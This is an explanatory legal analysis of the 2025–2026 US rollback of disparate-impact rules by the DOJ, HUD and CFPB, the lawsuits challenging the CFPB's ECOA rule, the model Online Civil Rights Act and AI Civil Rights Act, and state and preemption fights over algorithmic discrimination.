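The Justice Department repealed its Title VI disparate-impact regulations on December 10, 2025, effective immediately, without first publishing a proposal or inviting comments. It argues that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination, so agencies never had the authority to ban anything else.

This repeal is unusually hard to work around because *Alexander v. Sandoval* limits private suits under Title VI to intentional discrimination. If the EEOC scrapped its guidelines, a rejected job applicant could still bring a disparate-impact claim under Title VII, but a pupil or patient has no equivalent claim under Title VI once the regulations are gone.

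As an example of past federal enforcement, the Lawyers' Committee cites a 2016 finding by the Education Department's civil-rights office that Black students in one district were 6.84 times more likely than similarly situated white students to be suspended for lateness or truancy. The organization also cites November 2024 guidance in which the department said that federal civil-rights laws apply when schools use AI, including for teaching and safety, and warned that AI can spread discrimination because schools can use it on a mass scale. The December repeal covers only the Justice Department's own regulations, but EO 14281 also targets other agencies' Title VI rules.

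### HUD's proposal

On January 14, 2026, HUD proposed rescinding its disparate-impact regulations under the Fair Housing Act. The proposal was still pending on April 27, when Lehman (2026) wrote about it in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, and HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule since.

HUD's proposed repeal would have a modest legal effect. HUD accepts that *Inclusive Communities* binds it and says its proposal "does not change any requirements or affect any rights or obligations". It argues that courts should interpret the Fair Housing Act, since the Supreme Court decided in *Loper Bright* (2024) that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of a statute. The Legal Defense Fund replies that courts may still learn from an agency's experience and that HUD needs standards for its own investigations. Without a common rule, a landlord operating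 in several states could face a different test in each court. The Legal Defense Fund also notes that HUD has already dropped disparate-impact cases and withdrawn guidance, so much of the practical change has happened before any repeal.

The comment's two examples of algorithms are SafeRent, whose scores drew heavily on credit history and eviction records, and Meta's system for delivering housing ads, which the federal government challenged for steering ads toward white people and away from Black people. Private suits may not be enough in advertising cases, because people who never see an ad have little reason to suspect discrimination.

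The Legal Defense Fund also says that housing providers have an ongoing duty to look for less discriminatory alternatives. That goes further than the regulations it is defending, which require the person complaining to prove that such an alternative exists.

### The CFPB rule

The CFPB went furthest. Its final rule of April 22, 2026, states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not include an effects test. Lenders still may not use proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. Lenders that use ZIP codes only because they predict repayment therefore do not violate the new rule, even if this practice shuts out creditworthy Black borrowers.

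The rule also bars for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special-purpose credit programs, which serve groups that have had trouble getting loans. It narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, which now covers only words and images, not decisions about where to advertise. NFHA warns that lenders could use targeted online advertising to keep some groups from ever seeing an offer, and the CFPB acknowledged that lenders might exclude "certain groups of consumers" from campaigns. The agency answers that discrimination before an application remains illegal in other ways.

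Parts of the industry also opposed the change. The Innovation Council, whose members include Upstart, told the CFPB that disparate-impact liability offers a "pro-innovation framework" for preventing discrimination. NFHA used four language models to sort more than 64,500 public comments, and reported in its statement on the lawsuit that 96% of the unique comments opposed removing disparate impact. The CFPB adopted its proposal unchanged. NFHA says the agency often failed to respond to significant comments, as the law requires, though the number of comments on one side does not determine what a statute means.

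### The two lawsuits

NFHA sued on May 27, 2026, in federal court in Washington, D.C. The other plaintiffs are Rise Economy, a California nonprofit, and two companies that test lending models for bias, BLDS and SolasAI.

The organizations' central claim is that ECOA covers disparate impact. The act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and NFHA notes that the Supreme Court used the same phrase in *Griggs*. The act's history is stronger evidence, because the phrase in *Griggs* comes from the Court's opinion and not from Title VII. A 1976 Senate report on ECOA cited *Griggs*, the Federal Reserve adopted the effects test the following year, and Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the act to intentional discrimination. The CFPB replies that the text is clear enough to settle the question without considering the act's purpose and history.

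The plaintiffs also challenge how the CFPB made the rule. The bureau allowed a 32-day comment period that included Thanksgiving and did not prepare an analysis of the effects on small businesses. They add that Russell Vought, who signed the rule as acting director, held the post unlawfully.

The court must first decide whether the plaintiffs have standing, meaning that the rule has harmed them in a way a court can remedy. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says injury is the part of standing that organizations most typically struggle to prove. They must show that the rule "directly affected and interfered with" their core activities and drained their resources. NFHA says the rule does both. Lenders have used its FairLens platform to test models and compare ways of making them fairer, and they have less reason to do so without the threat of liability.

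The companies' injury is easier to see. SolasAI alleges that clients have paused their contracts and that it has delayed raising capital, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Housing Groups Sue To Block CFPB's ECOA Overhaul*. One plaintiff with standing is usually enough for a claim to proceed, though SolasAI's losses would not necessarily support the challenge to the rest of the rule. If the allegation is true, it also supports Bains's argument that the risk of a lawsuit makes companies test their models, since some stopped paying for tests when that risk fell.

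The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, and the rule took effect on July 21. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that Judge Beryl Howell has scheduled written arguments until January 12, 2027, so lenders are likely to operate under the new rule for some time.

The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations, represented by the Legal Defense Fund and the National Consumer Law Center, filed a second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026. It challenges the same three changes as the first (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Odette Williamson of the National Consumer Law Center said that credit discrimination persists, sometimes in "new and disguised ways" in AI-enhanced financial products. With the second suit, opponents of the rule can argue their case before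 another judge and, if they lose, appeal to a different court.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has meanwhile asked another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, to hold that ECOA does not allow disparate-impact claims. The Chamber's page on *Sixela Investment Group v. Hope Federal Credit Union* (2026) lists an August ruling that upheld judgment for the defendants, but no ruling on that broader question.

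The lawsuits carry a risk for the organizations. If a judge strikes down the rule only because of how the CFPB made it, the agency can try again. If the courts rule on what ECOA means, Consumer Finance Monitor expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB. If it did, private borrowers would also lose the disparate-impact claim, and a later administration could not restore it by regulation.

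## What do the organizations want from the states and from Congress?

If the Supreme Court removed disparate-impact liability from ECOA, Congress could restore it, and the states could meanwhile keep enforcing their own laws. The organizations are pursuing both federal and state action, and they want more than the old doctrine restored. In December 2023 the Lawyers' Committee published a model bill, the *Online Civil Rights Act*, which would also require companies to test their algorithms and tell people about them.

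### What the model act would prohibit

The act bars developers and deployers from offering, licensing or using an algorithm that causes a disparate impact in a "consequential action". A developer builds or substantially modifies the software, and a deployer uses it. Consequential actions include decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education, policing and public benefits. The act covers AI and techniques of similar complexity, even when the software only helps a person decide. It would not cover a simple diploma requirement like Duke Power's, so it would supplement Title VII rather than replace it.

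The Lawyers' Committee thinks existing law has too many gaps. In *Statement of David Brody* (2024), his testimony to a House subcommittee on the organization's behalf, Brody said that federal civil-rights law lets an online retailer charge women more or refuse to sell to Christians. He added that a company that does not meet Title VII's definition of an "employment agency" can use a discriminatory algorithm to find recruits. In *Mobley*, Judge Lin let claims against Workday proceed on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. The model act would make developers liable without the need for that theory.

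Its list of protected characteristics includes source of income, so the renters whom Harbor Group's chatbot turned away could have challenged the voucher policy directly. The list would not have helped the 15,000 people in the age case against Workday, because it leaves out age.

The act defines disparate impact as "an unjustified differential effect". Once the plaintiff has shown a differential effect, the company must prove that its practice is "necessary to achieve one or more substantial, legitimate, and nondiscriminatory interests". If the company proves this, the plaintiff can still win by showing that an alternative could serve the same interest with a smaller effect. The wording closely follows HUD's 2013 housing rule, which the Lawyers' Committee in substance applied to algorithms in every field the act covers.

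### The invented screener under the act

The hypothetical résumé screener passed 500 of 1,000 white applicants and 300 of 1,000 Black applicants. Under Title VII, a plaintiff who cannot identify which part of the process caused the gap must prove that the parts cannot be separated. The model act presumes that they cannot be separated unless the employer or vendor proves otherwise. That rule would make it harder for Workday to argue that its features are separate products, though the act does not define when several features count as one algorithm.

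The employer's validation study would matter under either law. "Necessary" could be a stricter standard than "job related", because an employer may show that the scores predict performance but struggle to show that it needs this particular tool.

At the third step, Title VII requires the plaintiff to show that the employer refused to adopt the alternative. The act requires only that an alternative exist, so an employer could be liable for not using a model it had never heard of. The act also does not specify how well the alternative must perform, so it would not have settled the dispute over Upstart's model.

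The model act would sharply increase employers' financial risk. A plaintiff who wins a disparate-impact case under Title VII can get back pay and a court order, but Congress reserved compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination. The model act allows punitive damages, plus three times the actual damages or $15,000 per violation, whichever is greater. It does not specify whether each applicant counts as a violation. The employer would owe at least $2.25 million, about what SafeRent paid to settle, if a court counted only the 150 Black applicants whom the second model would have passed, and at least $10.5 million if it counted all 700 rejected Black applicants.

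The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could all enforce the act. A private plaintiff would notify the FTC and her state's attorney general, who would have 60 days to decide whether to join the case. She would not have to file a charge with the EEOC, and an arbitration clause signed before the dispute could not keep her out of court. Brody argues that private suits are especially important to communities of color, which historically could not rely on the government to enforce their rights. The federal retreat since he testified has strengthened that argument.

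### What a rejected applicant would learn

A right to sue does little for someone who does not know that an algorithm evaluated her application. Lenders must already give reasons when they reject an applicant, but no general federal rule requires employers to disclose that software scored a résumé.

Under the act, the applicant would get a notice of no more than 500 words when she first dealt with the screener. After a rejection, she could ask for a free explanation. It would have to be "truthful, accurate, and scientifically valid" and name at least the three most important factors. She might learn that the screener had marked her down for a two-year gap in employment, her previous job titles and the wording of her résumé.

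That would give her something to challenge, but it would not reveal the racial disparity. She would depend on the act's testing rules for that. Before releasing or using an algorithm, a company must consider whether it could plausibly cause harm and, if so, hire an independent auditor. The developer's auditor examines the training data, how the developer tested the model on different groups, and what "reasonable steps to search for and implement less discriminatory alternatives" the developer took. This comes close to the duty to search that Black and colleagues propose, although the act only requires the auditor to report on the search and does not plainly require the company to make one.

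Every year after that, the deployer must check again for harm and hire an auditor if harm is plausible. The auditor measures the disparities, and the developer reviews the findings of its customers' audits. Full reports go to the FTC within 30 days, and companies publish summaries that leave out their trade secrets. The employer in the example would learn of the 60% ratio within about a year. Whether the applicant also learned of it would depend on what the FTC required in the public summaries.

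The act gives people a right to see, correct and delete their personal data, but its definition of personal data excludes most information that employers collect from job applicants. The applicant could get an explanation of her score but could not use the act to see the information it was based on.

### What became of the model act

The NAACP and the National Urban League were among the groups that endorsed the model legislation. Its drafters offered it for legislators to adopt "in whole, or at least in part", according to the Lawyers' Committee's launch statement. The timing looked good because, as Miller (2024) recalls in *Imagining the Possibilities for an Online Civil Rights Act*, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had just said AI legislation was months away. The Senate's AI report then disappointed the Lawyers' Committee, which said in *Senate AI Report Does Not Sufficiently Protect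 Civil Rights* that the supposed roadmap "seems more like a treadmill".

Senator Ed Markey introduced the AI Civil Rights Act on September 24, 2024 (NLIHC, *Senator Markey Introduces "Artificial Intelligence (AI) Civil Rights Act"*, 2024). It never left committee, according to Government Executive (2025). Markey and Representative Yvette Clarke reintroduced it on December 2, 2025, "in partnership with" the Lawyers' Committee, according to the group's 2025 statement.

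The House text, the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025), borrows heavily from the model. It repeats the definition of disparate impact almost word for word, along with the presumption that an algorithm's parts cannot be separated, the $15,000 minimum and the 500-word notice. Some of the shared language is older than the model, which adapted an earlier privacy bill and borrowed from several others, according to the Lawyers' Committee's page on the *Online Civil Rights Act*. The sponsors also changed a good deal.

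| | Model act | AI Civil Rights Act |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Not protected | Protected |
| Harm that triggers a full audit | Any adverse effect that is more than trivial | Mainly adverse effects tied to a protected characteristic |
| Explanation of a decision | On request | The FTC studies whether to require one |
| Personal data | Right to see, correct and delete | No such right |
| Private suits | Any person or class of persons | Any individual or class of individuals |

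The change to explanations matters most to the rejected applicant, who would still get the notice but not the three factors. The sponsors may have doubted that companies can explain complex models accurately, since under the bill the FTC would examine whether current technology allows it. The last row could affect the organizations themselves, because the bill defines an individual as a natural person. A nonprofit like Open Communities, which sued Harbor Group in its own name, might be unable to sue that way under this law.

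Clarke's bill had 21 cosponsors when she introduced it. The Senate version has five sponsors, all Democrats. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) records no action on the Senate bill since it was referred to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

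### Objections to the act

Cost is the most obvious problem. A developer and each of its customers would need separate audits, and the customers might have to repeat theirs every year. The model act does not exempt small companies, though it gives a "large business" extra duties, such as an annual certification by an executive. A landlord with a dozen apartments who used a screening score would probably need an auditor, because rejecting a tenant is an adverse effect.

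The Lawyers' Committee's *AI Civil Rights Act* page answers that civil-rights laws "didn't kill housing or job markets". That is true, but those laws generally did not require outside audits. In *Questions from Senator Thom Tillis for Damon Hewitt* (2023), Hewitt, the organization's president, predicts that assessments will foster innovation by building expertise and models of good practice. They might, but he does not estimate their cost. The bill's narrower definition of harm would spare some companies a full audit, but probably not many employers or landlords, whose decisions can easily affect protected groups differently.

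The organization's better answer to companies that say they already test for bias is that internal checks are not enough. The Upstart case supports this, because an outside monitor found the fairer models.

Critics could also object that the duties are vague. For example, the model act requires every algorithm to be "safe". Among other conditions, the company must reasonably conclude that the algorithm is unlikely to cause substantial harm, that its benefits to the people affected probably outweigh the harms to them, and that people can reasonably avoid the algorithm. A job applicant usually cannot avoid an employer's screener, so the act, read literally, could prohibit a screener that is accurate, fair and well tested.

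The drafters seem to have adapted the federal test for unfair business practices. Under that test, a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial harm, people cannot reasonably avoid the harm, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it, so a company passes if any one of these elements is missing. The model act instead requires the company to satisfy every condition. The Lawyers' Committee's summary of the *Online Civil Rights Act* describes a looser rule, that use of the algorithm must not be "unfair or deceptive". Legislators could fix this by rewriting one clause.

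The act would also strengthen the racial-balancing objection. Its definition of disparate impact sets no minimum size for the disparity, and the damages are high, so an employer might well decide that equalizing pass rates is the cheapest protection. The act also exempts algorithms that a company uses solely to expand its pool of applicants "to increase diversity or redress historic discrimination", which opponents would call permission to discriminate.

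The organizations can reply that the act prohibits only unjustified effects, and that the exemption covers recruiting but not hiring decisions, where Title VII would still forbid racial preferences. The act also exempts self-testing from its own ban on discrimination, which might reassure lenders who fear that looking for disparities will get them into trouble. But if the Supreme Court accepted Scalia's argument that disparate-impact liability is itself unconstitutional, the act's version would be as vulnerable as Title VII's.

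The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that writes model laws for the states, would protect developers instead. Under its *Technology-Neutral Anti-Discrimination Clarification Act*, a developer would be liable only if it intentionally discriminates, or directs or knowingly helps someone else to do so. The act would not change burdens of proof or defenses. SafeRent would probably have escaped liability under that law, leaving the landlord to defend a score it had not designed and might not be able to examine.

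### What the states are doing

With the federal bill stuck, the organizations can hope for results soon only from state law. Hall reports in *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* that New York amended its Human Rights Law on December 19, 2025, to recognize disparate impact in employment expressly. The law firm Ogletree Deakins says the amendment largely codified what New York courts already allowed. Codification still makes the doctrine harder for a later court to abandon. A separate AI civil-rights bill in the New York State Senate copies the federal bill's definition of a deployer almost word for word, so the model act has influenced state legislation too.

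In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general used existing consumer-protection and fair-lending laws to reach a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. The state alleged that Earnest's model used the loan default rate at each applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company had failed to test its models for such effects. Earnest agreed to test them and to report to the state. The facts resemble those of the Upstart dispute, but Upstart could refuse its monitor's advice, whereas the attorney general can take Earnest to court if it breaks the agreement.

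In May 2024, the ACLU filed an FTC complaint about "bias free" hiring tests, alleging that a personality test sold by Aon asked about traits linked to autism and mental-health conditions. On October 6, 2026, it also took a complaint about another vendor, Criteria, to California. Since October 2025, California's employment rules have expressly covered automated decision systems and made a company's testing for bias, or its failure to test, relevant to a discrimination claim. That gives employers and vendors there a reason to test even without a separate audit law.

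The guidance that 14 attorneys general issued on September 17, 2026, creates no new rights, and its effect will depend on the cases they bring. New Jersey went further in December 2025 by adopting a detailed disparate-impact rule that covers employment, housing and lending and applies to automated tools. The Mortgage Bankers Association is now suing over that rule.

### Can the federal government stop them?

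On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aims to replace separate state AI laws with a single national policy. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considers too burdensome.

The order singles out Colorado, where a 2024 law requires developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful differences in impact. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. In the order, Trump objects that the law might force AI models to produce false results. The law had not taken effect when he signed the order, because Colorado's legislature had postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026.

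An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself. Federal law displaces state law when Congress says so, when the two conflict, or when an agency with authority from Congress makes a valid rule. EO 14365 therefore relies on finding a conflict. It directs the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to an AI model's "truthful outputs". On this theory, a state that makes a company alter an accurate result is making it deceive people.

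The theory has some force if a state makes a lender change a correct prediction of default, but it fits the hypothetical screener poorly. The second model is as accurate as the first, so an employer that switches makes no more false predictions. It is also unclear whom the employer would be deceiving, since it chose the model itself. The FTC Act doesn't expressly preempt state law either, so the government would have to prove that the state law actually conflicts with the Act.

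EO 14281 is broader. It directed the attorney general to consider whether federal law preempts state laws that impose disparate-impact liability, which would include general civil-rights rules like New Jersey's as well as AI laws. Congress has made preemption difficult. ECOA preempts state lending-discrimination laws only where they are inconsistent with it, and the CFPB may not find a law inconsistent if it determines that the law gives applicants greater protection. Title VII preempts state laws that require or permit what it forbids, but otherwise leaves states free to go further.

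The New Jersey case may therefore depend on the same question as the federal dispute, which is whether a lender can comply without treating applicants differently because of race. If it can comply by removing unjustified barriers, state and federal law are compatible. Otherwise, the state rule requires what ECOA prohibits, and the mortgage bankers should win.

Congress could preempt state laws much more simply by passing a statute, and EO 14365 calls for a legislative proposal to do that. The Senate had already rejected the idea in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The civil-rights organizations do not reject all preemption. Brody told the House subcommittee in 2024 that a federal privacy law would have to be "at least as strong as the state laws" to justify restricting them. The AI Civil Rights Act would leave companies' duties under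 state law in place.
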